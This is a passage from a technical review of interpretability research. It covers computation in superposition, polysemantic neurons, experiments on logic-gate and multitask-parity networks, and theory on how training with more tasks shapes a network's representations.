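If exactly one circuit is active, a network can avoid these errors entirely. Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, divides a layer into blocks and gives each circuit its own pair of blocks. The input includes a code for the pair. At each layer, this code switches off every block except the one that should receive the signal, so the signal moves back and forth between the two blocks without interference. Each pair has its own weights, so the number of circuits grows with the square of the number of blocks. The construction suits a network in which the context determines a single task, but it does not directly extend to several active circuits. Gibson doubts that constructions with any noise between layers would work in practice,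 because neural networks can greatly amplify small differences.

### What packed circuits would look like to a researcher

How hard a packed network seems to interpret would depend on how researchers measured difficulty. In the rotation network, each neuron serves about 13 unrelated circuits, so no sensible label would fit the inputs that activate it. But if researchers set to zero all 24 neurons that one circuit uses in one layer, that circuit would fail completely, about 74 others would lose one of the six copies of each value, and the other 482 would not change. By this measure the tasks would look nearly separable, even though the layer has more than two circuit neurons for each real one.

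Finding those 24 neurons is the hard part. The researchers who built the network knew which neurons they had assigned to each circuit, but in a trained network someone would have to work this out. The weights are also misleading, because the connection between two neurons sums contributions from several circuits, and some connections carry a signal between unrelated circuits. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, and write that avoiding them was their main reason for tracing models one example at a time.

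### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Braun and colleagues introduced the best-known test case in 2025, a network with 50 neurons that has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had an error of about 0.06, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

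Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network added its input to its output through a slightly imperfect encoding. They show that this is equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the matrix M mixes other inputs into each answer. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with the mixing and continued its training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. This is good evidence that the network gained from the mixing and not from computing extra ReLUs, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network used M. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs.

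One of the researchers later found a version that does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, including those from ignoring half the inputs. The network still computed 50 functions and ignored 50 when trained on squared error, but with the fourth power it computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than if it had ignored half of them. The other exponents above 2 that they tried gave similar solutions.

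The solution resembles the hand-built ones. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations to another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. They could describe the network with three numbers and a list of which neurons each input used, and this description gave a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network. So crowding does not make a network impossible to understand, at least when researchers know its inputs and what it should compute. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar codes in a small network trained to identify which items in a large vocabulary were present.

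Training on the AND problem can give a very different result. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, typically with 1,000 neurons and three features on at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25 in a representative case. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 and no other features on, their activations are:

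| Features on | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features disturb these values, but the readout averages over so many neurons that most of the error cancels. Hänni and colleagues' construction has less noise in each neuron but averages over far fewer neurons for each pair. Newgas estimates, without a rigorous proof, that the dense solution is more accurate when few features are on. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many small weights. The networks used the dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own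 neuron.

A dense network is harder to interpret because no small set of neurons forms the circuit for one output. Ablating any group of neurons would slightly damage every output. But these networks had a single computing layer, with separate inputs and outputs for each feature, so they did not have to stop errors from spreading to later layers. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the corrected packing construction also found dense connections in one-layer networks. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive, each circuit used only a few neurons. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method, which sends both inputs to an output's own set of neurons, in small networks after ordinary training.

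Training can also produce mechanisms that avoid superposition. The post *Computation in superposition* describes a network trained to memorise pairs of names. The network partly used the mechanism its designers had predicted, but some neurons used a different one, which in its pure form can memorise any number of pairs with just two neurons.

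## Experiments with a counted number of logic and parity tasks

To test these theories, researchers need to vary the number of tasks a network learns and examine how its internals change. Logic gates, parity and arithmetic suit this because each rule has an exact definition, so researchers can count the tasks unambiguously. Few experiments have used them this way. In the clearest result, the number of rival explanations that fit a network fell as the network learned more tasks.

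### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list most of the possible explanations. Each network takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers, and outputs the result of one or more logic gates. A logic gate is a rule such as AND or XOR. XOR gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

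An explanation has to name an algorithm and say which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

1. Circuit first. Try every combination of neurons and connections, and keep the circuits that still compute the gate perfectly by themselves. Then go through each circuit layer by layer and list every gate that each neuron could be computing, given its activations.
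2. Algorithm first. Write down formulas that compute the gate, and look for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. To test a match, copy those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as the formula predicts. A match counts only if it passes for every pair of inputs.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits in a network that had learned XOR with three neurons per hidden layer. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas on this network, but both fitted, with 159 ways to match them to neurons.

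The totals count some interpretations separately even though they differ only in how they label a neuron's values. In another XOR network, two valid formulas were "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The neuron that stood for "not both" in the first formula stood for "both" in the second, and the neuron for "A or B" stood for "neither". The two formulas therefore describe the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped on two neurons. Other interpretations differ in substance, such as in which of two neurons stands for "A or B" in the first formula.

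### From one gate to six

Méloux and colleagues then kept the width at three and trained networks on one to six gates at once. They drew the gates from a list of eight: AND, OR, XOR, "if A then B", and the negation of each. All the gates used the same two inputs and each had its own output neuron, so every task applied to every input. They expected that a network trained on more gates would use its neurons more efficiently, and might use a smaller part of the network for each gate.

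In both searches, the average number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four (p = 0.05), but did not change significantly beyond four. This fits the hypothesis that more tasks leave fewer solutions, at least for very small networks.

The levelling off may have more to do with the gates than with the number of tasks. XOR equals OR minus AND, so a network that already computes OR and AND can get XOR by subtraction. The list also contains only four gates and their negations, so any five gates include at least one that is 1 minus another. The fifth and sixth gates may therefore have required little new computation. Méloux and colleagues don't discuss this, and testing it would require gates with more inputs, which allow many more independent rules.

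Width had the opposite effect, and a much larger one. For networks trained on a single gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. General models learn more tasks than narrow ones and also have more neurons, so the two effects oppose each other. The experiment varied tasks and width separately, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger in a large network. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

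All these counts are lower bounds. When Méloux and colleagues compared different widths and numbers of gates, they considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, because there were too many larger ones to check. Their interpretations also assigned each gate to a single neuron, although a network could spread a gate over several. Training with noisy inputs roughly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

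When a network learns more gates, each gate has fewer valid explanations among the same number of candidates, so finding a valid one isn't any easier. In these networks, 18 connections can influence the answer for any one gate, and there are 262,144 ways to keep some and remove the rest. This number is the same whether the network has learned one gate or six, because the other gates' output neurons don't feed into this one. A hidden neuron may also have to contribute to several gates, which makes its activations harder to label. Large networks have too many candidates to check them all, so researchers use shortcuts that usually return one circuit and don't show how many others would have passed the same test.

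### Multitask sparse parity

The gates all apply to every input. To study tasks that context selects one at a time, researchers often use multitask sparse parity, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Each input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines which task applies. The task bits are random, and each task is to compute the parity of its own small, fixed subset of them. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

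Suppose there are three tasks and eight task bits, and the task bits are 01101010. The right answer depends on the control bits:

| Control bits | Task | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 and 7 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 5 and 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |

So the full input 01001101010 has the answer 0. The network has to learn from examples which positions affect the answer.

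The problem became a standard test bed partly because researchers can independently set the number of tasks, the difficulty of each task and how often each one appears. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with between 10 and 500 hidden neurons on 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task depended on 3 of 100 task bits.

Parity also makes it clear whether a network has learned a task. If even one relevant bit is missing, the others give no information about the answer, so a network can't do fairly well by learning part of the rule. Michaud and colleagues found that networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was.

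A third advantage, which Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) point out in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, is that the tasks require completely uncorrelated functions, because no two tasks ever apply to the same input. This allowed the researchers to write a simplified model of learning and solve it exactly. After they fitted one number to a network trained on a single task, the model predicted when a network trained on five tasks would learn each one.

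The same property makes the problem unrealistic. Two parity tasks that depend on different bits share no useful intermediate result, whereas translating from French and summarising a French article clearly do. (*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) introduced a compositional version, which adds inputs that combine several tasks.) Multitask parity is therefore close to the worst case for crowding, in which each task brings its own features. It would be a good setting for measuring how crowding grows with the number of tasks, but Michaud and colleagues and Nam and colleagues mainly studied how well networks perform, not how tasks are divided among neurons.

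### Effective features

A later study did measure crowding on this problem. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to estimate how many features a layer holds when nobody knows what the features are:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. For each dictionary entry i, add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share, pᵢ.
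3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when more entries have similar shares.
4. Take F = exp(H(p)). This is the number of effective features.

F is 4 if four entries have equal shares, but about 2.6 if one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. Rare features add little to F, so F would rise more if a network learned 100 equally common tasks than if a few of the 100 made up most of the data.

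In 100 toy models that represented 20 known features with five neurons, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with one based on the models' own weights. The parity networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks of four bits each. In these networks, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the autoencoder's sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured with the same settings, and generally not as a literal count.

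Bereska and colleagues also trained parity networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Such noise can make neurons more polysemantic, but here it reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Neurons can therefore become harder to label even as the network holds fewer features. All the networks learned three parity tasks, so the results don't show how polysemanticity or the number of effective features changes as tasks are added.

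### Why clean algorithmic models may be unusual

Two other networks, one that reversed short sequences of numbers and one that sorted them, had little or no superposition even when Bereska and colleagues tried to force it. Tracr, a compiler that translates a readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, produced both networks. The reversal network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, or roughly 0.3 per dimension.

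Bereska and colleagues then passed the activations through progressively narrower layers. Effective features per dimension rose towards 1 and stopped there. When the layer had fewer than 12 dimensions, the network lost features and eventually failed, rather than representing more features than the layer had dimensions. The sorting network did the same at about 10 features, and transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks reached the same numbers as the compiled ones.

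This is probably because the features are not sparse. Reversing a sequence uses the same steps on every input, so most of the features are active most of the time. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues doesn't overlap such features either.

Many of the networks that researchers understand best run one algorithm on every input, so their features have little reason to overlap. A method that works on these narrow models has not yet been tested on much crowding. By contrast, Bereska and colleagues found more than ten effective features per dimension in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and training and the autoencoders had different settings.

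If the sparsity explanation is right, a single task with many rare features, such as translation, could produce just as much crowding as many tasks do. The lack of crowding in one-task networks therefore can't be attributed simply to their having only one task.

The amount of training also matters. Bereska and colleagues followed a network as it learned to add two numbers modulo 53. Its number of effective features dropped sharply when it stopped relying on memorised answers and began to add new pairs correctly, a delayed change that researchers call grokking.

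### Several kinds of arithmetic in one network

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, came closest to comparing polysemanticity in networks with different numbers of tasks. They trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. In the networks that learned both, individual nodes (an attention head or a layer of neurons, at one position in the text) served both operations. Given the digits 6 and 7, for example, a node may compute three values in parallel:

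- 3, the last digit of 6 + 7
- 9, the last digit of 6 − 7 after borrowing
- 1, the last digit of 7 − 6, for when the answer is negative

The network then uses the operation symbol and the sign of the answer to select one. This happened both in networks that started as addition networks and in networks that learned the two operations together from the start.

These nodes are only mildly polysemantic compared with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The three values are closely related, and carrying in addition works much like borrowing in subtraction, so someone who knows both operations can still describe what the node does. Learning the second operation also didn't make the networks less alike. In all 27 accurate networks that learned addition or both operations, Quirke and colleagues found the same set of steps in a valid order, although the nodes that carried out each step varied.

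The mapped circuits explained less in the networks with two operations. In a 5-digit addition network, the circuit kept 94% of the accuracy when Quirke and colleagues replaced everything else with average activations. In two networks that learned both operations, with 6 and 8 digits, it kept 89% and 92% for addition but only between 19% and 66% for subtraction. They later found the cause of this shortfall and fixed it, so it reflected gaps in their first map. The mixed networks also typically had three layers instead of two, so the number of tasks wasn't the only difference.

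In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) compared networks trained on one, two and three operations modulo 97: addition, multiplication and the sum of two squares. The operations shared layers, but each had its own output weights. Xu recorded the weights throughout training and calculated how much of their movement lay along a single direction. The share was 70–94% for one operation, 55–77% for two and 49–65% for three. The weights therefore followed a more complicated path when the network learned more tasks, but we can't infer from this whether the finished network is harder to interpret.

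Xu also found that the output weights for different operations were almost at right angles, and took this as a sign that the tasks read from separate directions. This is weak evidence because each operation has 97 × 128 = 12,416 output weights, and two random lists of that length would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, where 0 means a right angle. The weights could also look unrelated if two operations read the same directions but assigned different answers to them.

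Adding operations slowed learning. According to *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), each of the three operations generalised within 5,000 training steps when a network learned it alone. Xu's three-operation networks, trained with the same weight decay, took between 12,300 and 30,500 steps. If researchers stopped all networks after the same number of steps, they could be comparing a network that had generalised with one that was still memorising.

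### Sixteen tasks at a fixed training budget

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, varied the number of tasks over a wider range. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition, digit sums and divisibility, and did the same with tasks about permutations (orderings of a list). They then froze each network and trained linear probes (simple readouts) on its activations to predict properties the network had not learned. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the property in an easily readable form.

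For whole numbers, the probes explained 20% of the variation in these properties after training on one task and 37% after training on 16. For permutations, the figure rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight, then fell to 30% with 16. Probes on an untrained transformer explained 21.5%, so training on a single permutation task gave no advantage over random weights. Meng and colleagues also tested a simpler type of network, without attention, on whole numbers, and the probes did not improve in the same way.

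So learning more tasks can make information easier to read from a transformer with a probe. The transformer's features may still overlap, since a probe can also read overlapping features well.

Adding tasks also reduced the number of training examples per task. Every network trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 64 examples, so a network with one task received 1.28 million examples of it, while a network with 16 tasks received about 80,000 of each. The transformers' accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16. The probes improved even though the networks were worse at some of their tasks.

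In another test, Meng and colleagues gave the trained networks 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a number. Networks that had learned four tasks then got 0.3% of answers right, and those that had learned eight got 72%. But only the eight tasks included adding one, and when that task was left out of training, accuracy fell to 17%. Most of the apparent effect of the number of tasks seems to have come from this one closely related task, though removing it also gave the other tasks more training.

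Networks that learn the same tasks can be either entangled or fairly separable, depending on how they are trained. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five arithmetic rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), all applied to the same input. They silenced each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, and scored how strongly the important weights specialised in single rules. The median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty on the size of the weights, and 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty that pushes weights to zero. The early layers remained largely shared between rules. A study of the number of tasks would therefore need to keep such penalties fixed or test several strengths.

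### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures polysemanticity while changing only the number of tasks, and no published experiment appears to do so. Such an experiment could use effective features as its measure, or a score from *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) for how many tasks a unit serves. The score is the entropy of the task probabilities given the unit's activation. It is zero if only one task is possible given that activation, and log T if all T tasks are equally likely. Since the maximum grows with T, researchers would have to compare each score with its maximum before concluding that more tasks had made units more polysemantic.

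Researchers could test this with multitask parity by keeping the width at 64 neurons, raising the number of equally common tasks from 1 to 500, and giving every task the same number of examples. Repeating the experiment at several widths would help separate the effects of crowding from those of accidental sharing. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) used a similar design for three arithmetic operations, with networks of 315,000 to 2.2 million weights.

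## When tasks depend on the same hidden variables

Many tasks depend on the same few quantities, unlike parity tasks on different bits. For example, the distance between two cities and the compass direction from one to the other both depend on where the cities are. If a network learns these tasks from the cities' names alone, the cities' coordinates are hidden variables: they determine the answers but never appear in the input. Another task about the same cities may need no new features. It may only rule out some of the ways the network could have handled the earlier tasks.

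### Why more tasks could leave fewer solutions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use "representation" to mean the way a network turns inputs into activations. They argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so networks that learn more tasks should end up more alike. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis.

Part of this is true by definition. A representation that serves four tasks also serves any three of them, so adding a task can only shrink the set of workable representations or leave it unchanged. An example adapted from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, shows how this can happen. A self-driving car has a network with two detectors, one named "pedestrian" and one named "red light", and a fixed rule that stops the car if either is on. Training corrects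 only the final decision, so nothing forces the detectors to match their names. Now add a second task for emergencies, in which the car ignores the "red light" detector and stops only if the "pedestrian" detector is on. Four possible pairs of detectors do as follows:

| "Pedestrian" detector responds to | "Red light" detector responds to | Ordinary driving | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Red lights | Correct | Correct |
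| Red lights | Pedestrians | Correct | Wrong |
| Nothing | Either one | Correct | Wrong |
| Pedestrians | Either one | Correct | Correct |

All four versions do equally well when tested only on ordinary driving. The second task rules out two of the three faulty versions, but the third passes both tests.

Even when fewer solutions remain, there may still be a huge number of them, and they may differ in ways that don't affect performance on any of the tasks. A larger network also has more possible representations to begin with. In the logic-gate experiments, widening the network raised the number of valid explanations far more than adding gates lowered it.

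Huh and colleagues therefore need two further hypotheses. One is that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if a single best one exists. The other is that training favours simple solutions, especially in larger models. They also assume that all the tasks concern the same underlying world. Their mathematical argument assumes that every observation, whether a photograph or a caption, completely identifies the event behind it. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the strict argument doesn't cover this. They exempt special-purpose systems. A network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may rely on shortcuts that work only for its own task.

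Huh and colleagues compared 78 already trained vision models and found that those with better average scores on a set of standard tasks had more similar representations. But the models also differed in design, training data and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of training tasks. Similarity between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability but reached only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this low score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large unexplained differences.

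### Harder tasks and matching neurons

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had earlier proposed a similar idea, the contravariance principle, to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble parts of the brain. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions are. One task is harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By this definition, learning three tasks is at least as hard as learning any two of them.

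The principle assumes that network size stays fixed, and it should work best when the network is just large enough for the task. It compares two solutions to the same task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect even networks trained on different tasks to converge. Addition modulo 113 is easy in the principle's sense, because several sets of frequencies give correct answers.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a precise version of this for pairs of networks. Two networks match loosely in a layer if a fixed linear formula converts one network's activations there into the other's. The formula can mix neurons freely, so a loose match doesn't mean that any neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other. But if two ReLU networks match loosely in two consecutive layers, the neurons between those layers must pair up. Each ReLU puts a bend in its neuron's output at zero,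 and a linear formula can't remove or move that bend, so the bends in the two networks have to coincide.

The share of neurons in the layer that have an exact partner, apart from a change of scale, is at least

m/d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of the same design must use there to do the task well. A neuron counts as used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer reads it. If a task needs at least 900 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 90% of them must match. Adding a task can raise m but can't lower it, because any network that does both tasks also does the first one.

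A second theorem covers networks with no redundant neurons. If two such networks match loosely in their last layer, their earlier layers also match, neuron by neuron. Exceptions exist, but a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the exceptions.

It is also unclear how close real networks come to having no redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use most of their neurons, partly because larger models keep performing better, but nobody has measured m for such a model. In transformers, the neuron-by-neuron match applies to some components but not to the residual stream. Even where it applies, two networks could match perfectly while every neuron in both is polysemantic. The match would let a researcher reuse an explanation of one network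 for the other, but it wouldn't make the first explanation any easier to find.

### Finding a point from its distances to two boundaries

The arguments so far concern whether networks resemble each other. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, instead prove what a network must represent if it does enough related tasks well. Their setting works as follows:

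1. Choose a random point. Its coordinates are the D hidden variables.
2. At each time step, add fresh random noise to the point and pass the result through a fixed nonlinear function. This function scrambles the coordinates without losing any information.
3. Give these scrambled observations to a network. For each of N boundaries, the network has to report the probability that the original point lies on the positive side.

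The boundaries are straight, so with two hidden variables each one is a line across a plane. Each boundary defines one task, and all N tasks apply to every input.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging t unscrambled observations gives an estimate of the point, μ, whose error in any direction has a standard deviation of σ/√t. The correct probability for task i is then

Yᵢ = Φ(sᵢ√t/σ)

Here sᵢ is the distance from μ to boundary i, with a minus sign on the negative side, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. A point on the boundary gets a probability of 0.5, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the point moves away. Anyone who knows the noise level can therefore use the probability to calculate the distance.

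Suppose there are two hidden variables and two tasks. The first asks whether x₁ is above 0, and the second asks whether 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is above 0. With σ = 0.2 and four observations, σ/√t is 0.1. If the network correctly reports probabilities of 0.841 and 0.977, the point is one standard deviation from the first boundary and two from the second, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.2. This gives two equations:

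x₁ = 0.1

0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0.2

Each equation places the point on a line parallel to one of the boundaries. The lines cross where x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.175, so the two probabilities together determine both coordinates, although neither task requires reporting them. One task would only narrow the point's position to a line. A second task with a parallel boundary would not narrow it further, because the second distance would follow from the first.

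The general theorem requires noise, at least as many tasks as hidden variables, and boundaries that together depend on every direction in the hidden space. Under these conditions, any network that outputs the correct probabilities must encode μ, because the probabilities determine μ and the network computes them from its activations.

The encoding is also approximately linear. Networks usually compute a probability by passing a weighted sum of activations through an S-shaped function. This function is very similar to Φ, so the weighted sum must be nearly proportional to the distance. The coordinates are weighted sums of the distances, so they are also approximately weighted sums of activations. The representation is therefore abstract, meaning that each hidden variable has its own direction and a readout learned in one region also works in others.

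The theorem needs noise because, without it, the correct answers are only yes or no. A network could then do both tasks in the example perfectly while recording only which of four regions contains the point. Tasks beyond the minimum help when a network's probabilities are slightly wrong. If the errors are independent, the error in the position recovered from N tasks shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so going from 6 to 24 tasks roughly halves it.

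The guarantee applies only to the activations from which the network computes its answers. It does not cover the steps that produced those activations or what else they contain. It also assumes straight boundaries, although Vafidis and colleagues extend it to curved ones if the curves are gentle compared with the noise.

### Tests in recurrent networks and transformers

Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on such tasks. Most were recurrent networks, which process observations one at a time and carry their activations from each step to the next. These had 64 neurons and received 20 noisy observations of each point. They froze the trained networks and fitted a linear readout of the two hidden variables, using points from three quarters of the plane. In the remaining quarter, the readout explained 96% of the variation in the variables. A readout fitted on the whole plane explained 97%, so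 the networks encoded the variables in nearly the same way across the plane.

When the researchers increased the number of hidden variables, networks trained on fewer tasks than there were variables generalised poorly. Small transformers built like the language model GPT-2 generalised almost perfectly once the number of tasks matched the number of variables, while recurrent networks often improved more gradually. By that point the transformers also represented the variables in nearly perpendicular directions, which the recurrent networks did only with many more tasks.

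Adding noise during training had a similar effect to adding tasks. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise learned representations that generalised about as well as those from 12 tasks with less noise, even though the noisier networks classified fewer training points correctly. Experiments that compare networks trained on different numbers of tasks therefore need to keep the noise fixed.

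Training on more tasks made the hidden variables easier to read from the whole layer, but it didn't make individual neurons easier to label. In both types of network, each neuron responded to both hidden variables, so none could be labeled with just one. A layer with 64 neurons has plenty of room for two variables, so crowding doesn't explain this mixing. It resembles the harmless rotation of two features described earlier.

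Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, explain what it would take to separate the hidden variables into different neurons. If a readout can use every neuron, a layer that mixes the variables reversibly performs exactly as well as one that keeps them apart, however many tasks the network is trained on. But mixing can increase the number of neurons a readout needs. For a task that depends only on an object's colour, the readout needs one neuron if that neuron represents colour, but two if each mixes colour and size.

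Limiting how many neurons each readout can use favours neurons that each represent one hidden variable. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that every hidden variable gets its own neuron if each task depends on a small subset of the variables, these subsets vary enough across tasks, and each readout uses no more neurons than its task has relevant variables. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of tasks. In experiments, a version of the method also separated the hidden variables on tasks about images of simple 3D shapes. Training on many tasks can therefore produce neurons that are easy to label, but only if the readouts are also pushed to use few neurons.

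### Tasks that share structure and tasks that don't

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) compared tasks that follow the hidden variables with tasks that don't. Each input in the main experiments depended on five hidden variables. A separate network first scrambled these variables into a pattern spread over nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of its neurons active at a time. The network under study then learned yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random straight boundary in the five-dimensional space.

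Johnston and Fusi tested for an abstract representation by training a linear readout for a new task on one half of the space and testing it on the other half. They illustrate this with berries of different colours and shapes. If colour has its own direction in a network's activations, a readout trained to separate red from blue using only round berries will also work on long ones. If each neuron responds only to one combination of colour and shape, the readout fails on long berries.

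With one task, the network discarded almost everything except the answer, and its activations collapsed towards a single line. With two tasks, it kept a two-dimensional part of the hidden space. With eight tasks, readouts for new tasks were more than 90% accurate in the untrained half. With nine, linear readouts also explained more than 80% of the variation in the hidden variables' exact values, although the network was trained only to give yes-or-no answers.

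These networks received no noise, so Vafidis and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to them. Having many boundaries may partly make up for the lack of noise. 24 lines can divide a plane into as many as 301 regions, so 24 yes-or-no answers can locate a point fairly precisely.

Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. Each input has a list of correct answers, one for each task. If every task is a straight cut through the same five-dimensional space, these lists vary mainly along at most five directions, however many tasks there are. Training strengthens the part of the network's activity that varies in the same way as the lists. The main part of the representation therefore has about as many dimensions as there are tasks or hidden variables, whichever are fewer.

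The contrasting grid tasks divide the hidden space into a grid and assign each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers still depend on the hidden variables, but nearby points can have unrelated answers, and knowing the answers to one grid task is almost no help in predicting the answers to another. The lists of answers to 15 such tasks therefore vary along about 15 directions. Networks that learned only grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the five variables, and finer grids made the representation even less abstract.

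Johnston and Fusi then trained networks on 15 straight-boundary tasks together with a growing number of grid tasks. The representation became moderately less abstract with more grid tasks, but it kept much of its structure even with 45 of them. The straight-boundary tasks all support the same five directions, whereas each grid task supports a different one. The network seems to have kept the shared structure and added a smaller, irregular component for the grid tasks.

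The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't predict crowding well. A hundred straight-boundary tasks on five variables need only about five main directions, while a hundred unrelated tasks may need a hundred or more. In the earlier example with 1,000 neurons, adding tasks caused crowding only because each one required its own features.

A language model probably learns both kinds of task. Questions about distance and direction depend on the same coordinates, but memorising phone numbers is more like learning a random grid. Nobody knows what proportion of its training resembles each kind, so we can't predict from these results whether training on a broader mixture of text would make a given layer more regular or more crowded.

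A task doesn't have to supply information about every input. When each task applied only within part of the hidden space, Johnston and Fusi's networks needed 14 tasks instead of eight to pass 90%. When each training example came with the answer to only one task, they needed 11. Vafidis and colleagues argue that the constraints from different tasks still have to act on the representation together. Networks that are cued to do one task at a time can ignore variables the current task doesn't need, and some form separate clusters of neurons for related tasks.

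The result also held for images of chairs and simple shapes, and for networks that learned from rewards. It was weaker when the input was so tangled that a linear readout couldn't do the tasks even with data from the whole space. Like the theorem, it covers only variables that the tasks use. If the tasks depend on three of the five variables, Johnston and Fusi expect the network to represent only those three abstractly.

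### Seven tasks about one map

In the experiments by Johnston and Fusi and by Vafidis and colleagues, the tasks differ only in where their boundaries lie. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used different kinds of tasks. The hidden variables were the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Small transformers received only an arbitrary code for each city, not its coordinates. They learned up to seven geometric tasks, such as calculating the distance between two cities, calculating the area of the triangle formed by three, or determining whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another.

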